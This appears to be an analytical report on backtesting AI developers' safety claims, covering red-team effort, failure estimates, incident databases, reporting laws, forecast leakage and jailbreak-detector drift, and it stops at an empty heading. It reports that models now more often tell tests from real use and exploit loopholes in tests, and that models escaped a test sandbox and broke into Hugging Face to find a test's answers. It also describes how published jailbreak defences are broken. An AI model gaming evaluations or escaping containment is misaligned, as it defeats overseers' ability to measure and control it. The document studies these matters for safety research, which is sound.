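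Nobody publishes how many hours outsiders spend attacking each model, but the public record leans towards well-known companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study comparing 1,901 AI incidents with what companies tell investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's products may cause more trouble, or more people may use them and more journalists may write about them. According to the study, incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

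Search effort before release also varies, and outside testers say it is shrinking. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testers often have to share one connection to the model with capped use, so they run out of capacity before finishing a large test. Testing is also getting more expensive. The head of the testing company EquiStamp said a properly hard test of hacking skills would need software flaws that nobody has published, and a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Testers are also in a weak position to demand more access because developers give it voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testers "have to stay on their good side".

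Testers may also learn less from an hour of testing than they once did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed no matter how much time testers have.

All this makes trends hard to interpret. If a developer's claims fail more often this year than last, its judgement may have got worse, it may have given testers less time, or outsiders may have attacked its models harder after release. A backtest should therefore record the hours of testing, the number of testers and the kind of access they had, both before and after release. Even extensive testing may miss the worst dangers. Kaur (2026) examined eight sets of tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and judged them adequate for common harms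 but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

When two teams have searched the same model, the overlap between the failures they found gives some idea of how many both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating the defects each inspector found as a catch.

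Suppose one team finds 20 failures in a chatbot and another finds 15, with 5 in common. The first team had found 5 of the second team's 15, or one third. If it found one third of all the failures there are, the total is 60:

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The teams have found 30 different failures between them (20 + 15 − 5), so an estimated 30 remain unfound.

The estimate is rough because it rests on an overlap of only five. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small counts, adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives 55 instead of 60. The usual 95% interval around 55 runs from below 30, the number of failures the teams have already found, to about 83. The teams may therefore have missed anywhere from almost no failures to more than 50.

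A bigger problem is that the method assumes the teams search independently. Suppose there are 60 failures, but both teams use the same automated attack tool, so 10 of the failures they find are the same instead of 5. The estimate falls to 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together they have found 25 different failures, so they would conclude that only 5 remain, when the true number is 35.

The estimate can be too low even if the teams never communicate, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose 20 of the 60 failures are easy to find and 40 are hard, and each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team then finds 20 failures, and on average both teams find about 13 of the same ones, nearly all easy. The estimate is about 30, half the true number. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that the method breaks down in software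 inspection when the lists are dependent. Overlap data cannot test the assumption of independence, so the scorer has to judge it from how the teams worked.

If one team looks only at chemistry and the other only at hacking, they will share few finds and the estimate will instead be far too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which concerns citations inside computer-checked proofs, describes a similar case. Two programs searched for citations, one by label and one by name, but authors tend to cite in only one of these ways, so the overlap was small and the estimated total too large. False finds also raise the estimate, which doubles if half of one team's list consists of mistakes that the other team doesn't share.

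For AI models, the teams also need to agree on when two prompts exploit the same weakness, because anyone can reword a working jailbreak in many ways. They also need to attack the same version of the model. Even then, the method can't count failures that neither team had any chance of finding, such as those that appear only after weeks of use. I am therefore inclined to treat a small overlap as a warning that many failures probably remain, and a large one as only weak evidence that few do.

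### Patches and releases that never happen

Developers can change a system during the period over which its failures are counted. Mengesha and colleagues used figures from OpenAI to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model responded badly to users in difficult conversations about suicide or self-harm. Their estimate is about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. They then applied these rates to all chatbots in the United States, which gives a rate of about a third for 2025 as a whole, though none of the versions had that rate. A claim made in January 2025 about the system at that time would look much better than it should if it were checked against the full-year rate.

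A scorer can treat each substantial change as a new release and the claim about the old version as censored, meaning that observation of it ended at the change. This assumes that censored claims are as likely to fail as the rest. Developers are most likely to patch the versions that most need it, so the estimated failure rate comes out too low. If the developer patched because somebody reported a failure, the scorer should count that failure. But outsiders can't distinguish routine maintenance from a patch for a flaw that the developer found itself and didn't disclose. It would help if developers kept old versions available to researchers, who could then try later attacks on the model that the claim was about.

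The record also depends on which models developers release. Team B in the earlier example warned about 22 of 100 releases, and 16 of those later failed. If the developer had cancelled all 22, the record would contain only the team's 78 reassurances, four of which were wrong. A team with 22 groundless warnings and the same results on the other 78 would then have the same record. A backtest of released models can therefore show how often reassurances are wrong, but not how accurate the warnings were.

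Extra safeguards cause a similar difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. As with Claude Mythos Preview, a lack of attacks wouldn't show whether the caution was necessary. It is better to score the judgements about capability and safeguards separately. Researchers can check the first in controlled trials with the safeguards off, and the second by trying to bypass the safeguards.

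Some failures happen before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to find the test's answers. The company had switched off the models' safety filters for the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. At least one of the models was not yet public. An outcome window that starts on the release date would exclude this incident, so claims about a developer's internal use of its models need their own claim dates.

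### What incident databases count

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. If the victim had been less watchful, the incident might have taken much longer to surface. KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes at the time, and that other developers' silence did not show that they had had none. By September, Meta had disclosed incidents too, according to Mission Local.

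A scorer might turn to public incident databases for a wider view. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter such a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the incidents that reached each filter got through, only one in 64 would enter the database. The real proportions are unknown and surely differ by type of harm. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user is likely to get through, while a credit-scoring model's less visible penalty for certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is not.

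The AI Incident Database, one of the two best-known collections, relies on volunteers to submit reports, mostly news articles, which human editors then check. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026. It accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", so an entry doesn't establish that the harm occurred. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named people. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that the reports are almost all in English and that one prolific volunteer often submits most of the reports on a given incident. One such volunteer described stopping when new articles added nothing or time ran out.

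The OECD's monitor is larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", or events that could plausibly lead to an incident. It uses language models to sort groups of related articles from a news service. It processes news in four-day stretches, so it may record the same incident several times if coverage continues. It also picks up general articles about trends.

The number of entries in either collection depends on how widely people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, people report more incidents when AI is in the news, but journalists may stop covering individual cases as it becomes routine. A rise in the count could therefore come from wider use, more frequent harm, more reporting, or some combination of these.

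Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the causes for conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They found 8 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but two of the 12 summarised harm to so many people that the total number of harms in 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025.

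The team estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations of this kind rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell by almost half, even as the number of database entries rose sharply. The estimate rests on the extrapolation from ChatGPT described above, and the team put only a 59% probability on its conclusion that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. But anyone who had read the database counts as rates would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation, which is probably wrong.

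Databases of failures can still help a backtest find claims that turned out to be wrong. A scorer can take an entry, identify the model and version, and check whether the event contradicts a claim. But the absence of an entry is no evidence that a claim held.

### What developers must report, and to whom

Laws that require developers to report failures could fill some of these gaps. The main American one is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

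Few of the failures discussed so far would qualify. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
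- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A published jailbreak with no further consequences is not on the list. The attack on Hugging Face was not on it either, according to the state. Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom it had given access. Those investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, though the company had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which someone scoring a claim about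 those safeguards would want to know.

Even when an incident qualifies, outsiders can't read the report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with legislators, the governor and other agencies, but the reports may be redacted to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information. As of December 2026, the first summary has yet to be produced. Once it is, a scorer still won't be able to match an anonymous incident to a particular model's system card.

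The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 55 is more relevant for now. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

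A Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Its third draft, as quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), would have committed companies that sign it to reporting the chain of events behind an incident and analysing its root cause, including the outputs that led to it. This is close to the information a backtest needs. The final Code, from July 2025, also calls for monitoring after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how to analyse the results. They add that no EU body has a mandate to compile or publish the incident reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

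So neither system is public enough for outsiders to run a backtest. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow and doesn't require publication either. California may go further. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, the governor's office cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, and recommended expanding incident reporting, though this is not yet law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

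California could run a backtest without publishing anything. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The same office receives the incident reports, so it could compare these dated assessments with some of the events that might contradict them, though under the present thresholds it may have very few events.

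## Splitting the record by date and preventing leakage

Anyone who runs a backtest knows things that nobody knew on the claim date. Leakage occurs when this later information influences the prediction, the choice of cases or the labels, so the score no longer measures foresight. Even a scorer who tries to ignore which models later failed may read web pages that have changed since the claim date, or use an AI model whose training data describes the failures.

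### The procedure

A scorer can keep most leakage out by doing the work in a fixed order.

1. Archive each claim as the developer first published it, and keep later versions as separate documents. A scorer who saved only the corrected system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would miss the conflicting risk ratings in the original.
2. Fix the claim date, normally the day of publication. If the developer later rewrites the claim, the new wording is a new claim with its own date.
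3. Freeze the inputs, the case list and the failure rule. The inputs are the documents and test results that a forecaster may use, none of them later than the claim date. The case list should follow from a rule that ignores outcomes, such as "every model that these five developers released in 2025 with a system card".
4. Set the outcome window, and choose a day some months after it closes for looking up the outcomes.
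5. Give the claims to people who don't know the outcomes, and have them write down the event, the population and the probability that each claim conveys. Other people, who haven't seen those entries, then judge whether each event happened.
6. Put the two sets of entries together and calculate the scores.

The scorer should deposit the frozen files somewhere public before looking up any outcomes, so that others can check that nothing changed afterwards. Removing the names of the developer and the model helps keep the outcomes from the readers, but someone who follows AI news may recognise a model from its test results. Forecasts registered before release, like those made at OpenAI, avoid most of these problems.

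### Why the split has to follow the calendar

A backtest can also score a prediction method, such as a statistical model that learns from past releases which kinds of claim tend to fail. The method needs some cases to learn from and others to be tested on. Machine-learning researchers commonly divide the cases at random.

Splitting the cases at random leaks information because one discovery can expose related failures in many systems. Suppose that in June somebody discovers a trick that breaks 12 chatbots released in May. If the scorer randomly assigns 80% of all cases to the training set, about ten of these failures will end up there and about two in the test set. The method learns from the ten that chatbots of this type fail and uses this to predict the other two, even though none of the 12 failures were known in May, when the developers made their claims.

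Malware research gives an idea of how much splitting by date can matter. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested Drebin, a well-known malware detector, on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. It measured performance with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of malicious apps caught. Drebin scored 0.85 with random splits, but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018. A neural network that used the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

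Random splits overstate a detector's performance because the training set probably contains at least one member of every malware family, whereas new families keep appearing once a detector is in use. Leakage may not explain the whole drop in performance, though. The dated test also trained the detectors on one year of apps instead of most of five years' worth, and used them for up to four years without an update.

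Kan and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. Every training example must be older than every test example. The malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period, or the detector may merely learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set must contain a realistic share of malicious apps, which they put at about 10% for Android. Raising the share to 90% increases the Drebin detector's score on the dated test from 0.47 to 0.53, although the detector is no better.

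These rules also apply to safety claims. If most of the failed claims date from 2024 and most of those that held date from 2026, a method could score well just by recognising old models. If half the cases on the list are failures but the real share is one in twenty, the method's warnings will look far more reliable than they would be in use.

A single cut-off date makes the result depend on what happened just after it. If a new kind of attack appears the following week, every method will score badly. With rolling dates, the method first learns from everything known by the end of March and predicts what will happen to the releases of April to June. It then learns from everything known by the end of June and predicts the next quarter, and so on. The scorer gets several results and can check whether they are stable. This is also close to how a regulator would use the method, updating it as evidence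 came in.

The slots have to be long enough to hold a useful number of cases. Kan and colleagues could use single months because nearly every month had over 1,000 apps. Safety claims are so few that a quarter may be too short. Some claims' outcome windows will also still be open at each cut. If the cut is on 1 April, a claim from mid-March with a 90-day window is still censored, so the training data must not label it as having held.

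### Labels that nobody had yet

Sorting the claims by date doesn't prevent leakage if the labels reflect later discoveries. Suppose that on 1 April the record contains 20 earlier releases. Three have known failures, and four more have flaws that researchers will find in the summer. A method that forecasts on 1 April should learn from data that labels only the first three as failures. If the scorer labels all seven as failures, the method benefits from discoveries made months later.

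*Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) reports that training a malware detector on labels that would not yet have been available raised its measured detection rate from 72% to 91%, at a fixed false positive rate of 0.5%.

Training only on the labels available at the time makes prediction harder. *Learning from What We Know* (Garg, 2020) studies methods that predict which parts of a program contain security flaws. Under realistic conditions, any part without a reported flaw counts as clean during training, even if someone finds a flaw in it later. The methods therefore learn partly from wrong labels, and existing ones performed poorly as a result. Those results are still a fair test, because anyone making the prediction at the time would have had the same wrong labels.

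By contrast, the outcomes used for scoring should come from the fullest record available on the day of scoring. A backtest of a prediction method therefore needs two sets of labels, and building both requires a record of when each failure occurred and when it was discovered. *Today's cat is tomorrow's dog* (2025) notes that labels for software flaws keep changing as people discover more flaws, so a method's past performance may not match its future performance.

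### Cases chosen for how they turned out

An easy way to spoil a backtest is to start from a list of famous failures and check whether the system cards contained any warnings. Such a list leaves out the safety claims that held up, so a method that always predicts failure would get every case right.

A subtler form of leakage affects cases with distant deadlines. One forecasting set contained only questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. It included the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a "yes" could have settled that question so early, so a forecaster who knows how the set was built can answer correctly without knowing anything about Sudan. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this logical leakage. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early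 in this way, and at least 10% in another set were trivial for the same reason.

Safety claims have the same problem. Suppose a developer claims that nobody will find a universal jailbreak for its model before the end of 2027. If that claim appears in a list of settled cases in December 2026, it must have failed. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of scoring. This excludes the most recent cases, which may be the most interesting. A scorer who wants to keep them can include every claim from the period, settled or not, and treat the open ones as censored. Either way, a claim should get onto the list because of its date rather than because something happened to it.

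Questions written after the event can also give away the answer. Some researchers have generated forecasting questions from old news reports, but news is mostly about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer the yes/no questions in one such dataset with over 80% accuracy. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. They estimated that over 90% of the dataset consisted of questions this specific, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. The dataset's creators had added altered questions with the opposite answer, but this only partly solved the problem.

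Categories of failure can leak in the same way. Since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, "escape from testing" has seemed an obvious category of risk. A scorer who marks down 2024 cards for lacking a section on escapes is grading them against a later list. Giving a prediction method "mentions escapes" as an input also leaks information about what later turned out to matter.

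The scorer can avoid this by taking the categories from a list published before the earliest claim date and adding one called "other". New kinds of failure, which may be the most important, then all end up in "other". Reporting how many land there would show how much the old list left out. A developer who never mentioned escapes made no claim about them, so an escape counts against the developer's foresight but not against the accuracy of its claims.

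### Web pages that have changed since

Forecasters in a backtest usually need some background reading, and the simplest way to limit it to earlier pages is a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested such filters on 393 resolved forecasting questions with Google and 389 of the same questions with DuckDuckGo. For each question, they searched for pages from before the day the question opened and fetched about 100. Roughly a third of the pages contained later information. At least one page contained a major leak for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one revealed the answer for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

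The team then measured how leaked pages affect a language model's forecasts on 93 questions. With only clean pages, the model had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages and barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. With the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.108. The gap between these scores overstates the average effect of leakage, because the researchers chose questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. They also used the same model to find the leaks and to make the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way twice. On a sample of 134 pages, the model's grades matched those of human readers 76% of the time, and most of the mismatches were one grade apart.

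El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past the filter. Publishers update old pages, as with a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Sidebars on old articles advertise new ones. Some pages carry the wrong date, such as one marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by omission. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which reveals that none had begun by 2024.

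Search engines may also rank old pages by what has become important since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited results to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute came up prominently, though the institute became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Filtering out pages that contain later information doesn't fix the ranking, and it can introduce another error. The original version of a removed page may have pointed to the wrong answer, and a forecaster who read it at the time would have done worse.

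Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined several defences against leakage when testing an AI forecasting agent. The search engine filtered results by date, and a language model then read each one and discarded any that seemed to contain information from after the forecast date. The agent's data tools stopped at the same date, and it couldn't open pages where the answer was likely to appear. Afterwards, a different model audited 2,272 search results. According to its judgements, the filter had caught 320 of 341 leaks (94%), and about 1.5% of the results that reached the agent were leaks.

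The filter also threw away 577 (30%) of the clean results. Although the leak rate per page was low, at least one leak got through for 14 of the 76 questions on which the agent searched the web. Murphy cautions that the auditor was a language model and that no human had verified its verdicts.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a collection of pages saved on known dates, although they did not test one. Building a collection for forecasting questions about the whole world would be a huge job, but safety claims need far fewer pages. On the date of the claim, the scorer could save the system card, the developer's posts, the outside testers' reports and a copy of an incident database, and let the forecaster read only these.

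### Models that remember the outcome

A language model can leak the outcome without searching, because its training data may include it. One simple remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after the claim date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions had resolved before any model's training data ended, and the rest after every model's training data ended. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Human forecasters had found the two sets almost equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so models that complied fully should have done about equally well on both. The instruction closed 48% of the performance gap between the sets.

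Readers can't tell from a model's explanation whether it used the outcome. With the instruction in place, models trained specifically for reasoning wrote explanations with no later information 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than the other models. Yet their advantage on the old questions was larger, at 0.097 Brier points compared with 0.067 for the others.

A later jailbreak may affect how a model encodes an old claim, without any sign of this in the model's explanation. A model that judges whether a failure occurred does need the outcome, but it must not be given the forecasts.

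The safest choice is a model whose training ended before the claim date, but published cutoff dates are only approximate. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November. It then gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, though it may have guessed, because the press had already discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months, or going by the model's release date, since its weights normally don't change after that. For claims from early 2024, this would limit the scorer to models from 2023, which were much weaker.

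If a newer model has to do the work, the scorer can try to measure how much it leaks. A common check compares the model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treats better scores on the earlier ones as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check is unreliable. They gave five leading models only questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, so none of the models could have seen the answers. Four of the five still did enough better on the earlier questions than on the later ones to look contaminated. A model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, and this produces the same pattern of scores as leakage.

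They also proved that no number of additional questions can separate the two. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.10 on the old questions, its honest score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1, based on those scores alone. Part of the 52% that Li and colleagues found may therefore come from better background knowledge rather than remembered answers. They have stronger evidence for remembered answers from two models that got abruptly worse at their own cutoffs, four months apart, because background knowledge should fade gradually. In a backtest, though, background knowledge from after the claim date is leakage too.

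Even a faint memory can distort a score. Suppose a model would honestly give a failure a 20% chance, and the failure happens. Its Brier penalty is 0.64. If a trace of memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the penalty drops to 0.16, so half the information has removed three quarters of the penalty. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes this share of the penalty:

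w(2 − w)

To measure leakage, Zhang and Stadie need a comparison outside the scores. One option is a reliable cutoff date, where a model's real skill should change smoothly but its memory of the answers stops abruptly. The other is a second model that hasn't seen the answers but is otherwise affected by the timing of questions in the same way. Adding the estimated leakage to the measured Brier score gives a corrected score, but the cutoff method measures leakage only near the cutoff unless the scorer makes further assumptions.

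They tested this by planting leakage. They trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, but included the outcomes in only one copy's documents. That copy gained about 0.01 Brier points on questions for which it had seen one document, 0.063 on those for which it had seen 64, and nothing on those for which it had seen none. The cutoff method detected the leak but estimated it at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024, partly because the extra training had also changed the model's answers to other questions.

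Zhang and Stadie found a clear jump of 0.078 at the cutoff for one leading model in actual use, GPT-5.5. They found no significant leakage in several others, but their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. The GPT-5.5 estimate relied on 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. A backtest of safety claims will rarely have that many cases, so it probably can't correct for leakage this way.

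*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents TimeSPEC, a system that tries to block leakage while the model is forecasting. It breaks the model's reasoning into separate statements, looks up when each became public and discards any that are too recent. It then searches for replacements, checks those too, and bases the final forecast only on statements that passed. The paper reports what share of the reasoning behind forecasts on 1,942 old questions came from leaked statements. For one model, date-filtered search on its own raised this share from 5.2% to 13.1%, while TimeSPEC lowered it to 1.8%. Across three models, TimeSPEC cut leakage by 83% to 89% compared with date-filtered search, and accuracy (one minus the Brier score) fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

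Preventing leakage lowers accuracy more on some tasks than on others. When the researchers asked a model to rank shares as of December 2019 by their returns over the following six months, date-filtered search scored 0.724 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 73% of the reasoning leaked. TimeSPEC scored 0.613. Much of the difference presumably came from knowledge of the pandemic. On US Supreme Court cases, where a forecaster can learn a lot from older rulings, the score fell only from 0.835 to 0.818.

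TimeSPEC also needs many extra searches and model calls. A more serious problem is that it checks what the model writes, and Li and colleagues found that forecasts can reflect a remembered outcome even when the written reasoning shows no sign of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the information stays in the model. With only a few dozen claims to encode, it would probably be better to pay people who don't know the outcomes than to try to stop a model from using them.

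### A date split on real jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) applied a date split to a safeguard in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated from February to December 2023, trained a small language model on the first month to detect the jailbreaks, and ran it unchanged on the remaining nine months. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end. A developer who tested it early and reported the 0.2% miss rate would have been right at the time, but the claim would have been wrong by December.

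A random split would have hidden this decline, because the detector would have trained on examples from every month.

Weekly retraining prevented most of the missed jailbreaks. Each week, the current detector labelled the new queries, and the team trained the next version on those labels without correcting them. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of benign queries, the weekly version missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the unchanged detector. Retraining on perfect human labels did no better. But when the team gave the detector human labels for only the first week instead of the first month, the self-labelled version couldn't get its false-alarm rate down to 0.1%.

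Self-labelling works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. The team also tested the retrained detector on two kinds of computer-generated attack absent from the training data. Of the attacks that produced harmful replies, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A separate system replaced the harmful request inside a suspicious prompt with ten others and checked whether a model still complied. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. On the main dataset, however, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that worked, even with false alarms allowed to rise to 1%.

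The data are three years old and cover only single-message jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. The timing is also partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from just 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten of these prompts at random, favouring those whose votes were high or rising fast, and added harmful requests from other collections. They treated each prompt as new on the day its votes peaked, though people may have been using it for weeks. The 5.5% rate therefore comes from a reconstructed stream of attacks, and the rate on a real service could have been higher or lower.

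The study's most important limit is its assumption that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin re-tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and broke through most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

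## Predicting rare failures from small tests

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries, then release it to users who send billions a day. If one query in 10 million gets a seriously harmful answer, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including one, while a billion queries would include about 100. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a jailbreak can fail in thousands of test attempts and still work after a million in use. The zero-failure bound gives only an upper limit on such risks, so to forecast them, researchers have tried measuring how close each test query came to causing a failure.

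### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. The number of answers can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request.

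These percentages depend heavily on the language model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also found that models with similar scores when tested on a few answers per prompt can fail at quite different rates when tested on many. Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial but warns that answers from a deployed system may be correlated, which would make the estimated rates less certain than they look.

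### Extending a line from the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare failures using each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. These probabilities show which queries came closest to failure, even if every answer in the test was safe. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few riskiest queries, so the team forecasts the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

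The first step is to convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, and one in 10,000 gives −2.22.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

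By the usual convention, the i-th highest of m test scores has a share of i/(m + 1). Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores with ordinary least squares. To forecast the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The paper prints the last formula with the sign of b reversed, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) Converting the score back into a probability gives:

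p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

In an invented example, a developer tests 999 queries, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The riskiest query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has one in a million. Their shares are 1/1,000 and 10/1,000, so a is about −5.68 and b about −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51 and Q(n) is −1.41, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. With this slope, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds.

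| Number of queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

Small changes in the slope greatly change the forecast. If the riskiest test query had a probability of one in 100,000 instead, and the other scores still lay on a line down to the same tenth score, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 3,000, roughly 50 times lower.

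The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the share of cases above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this family partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. They reasoned that drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but a particular model's scores may not follow it.

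### How accurate the forecasts were

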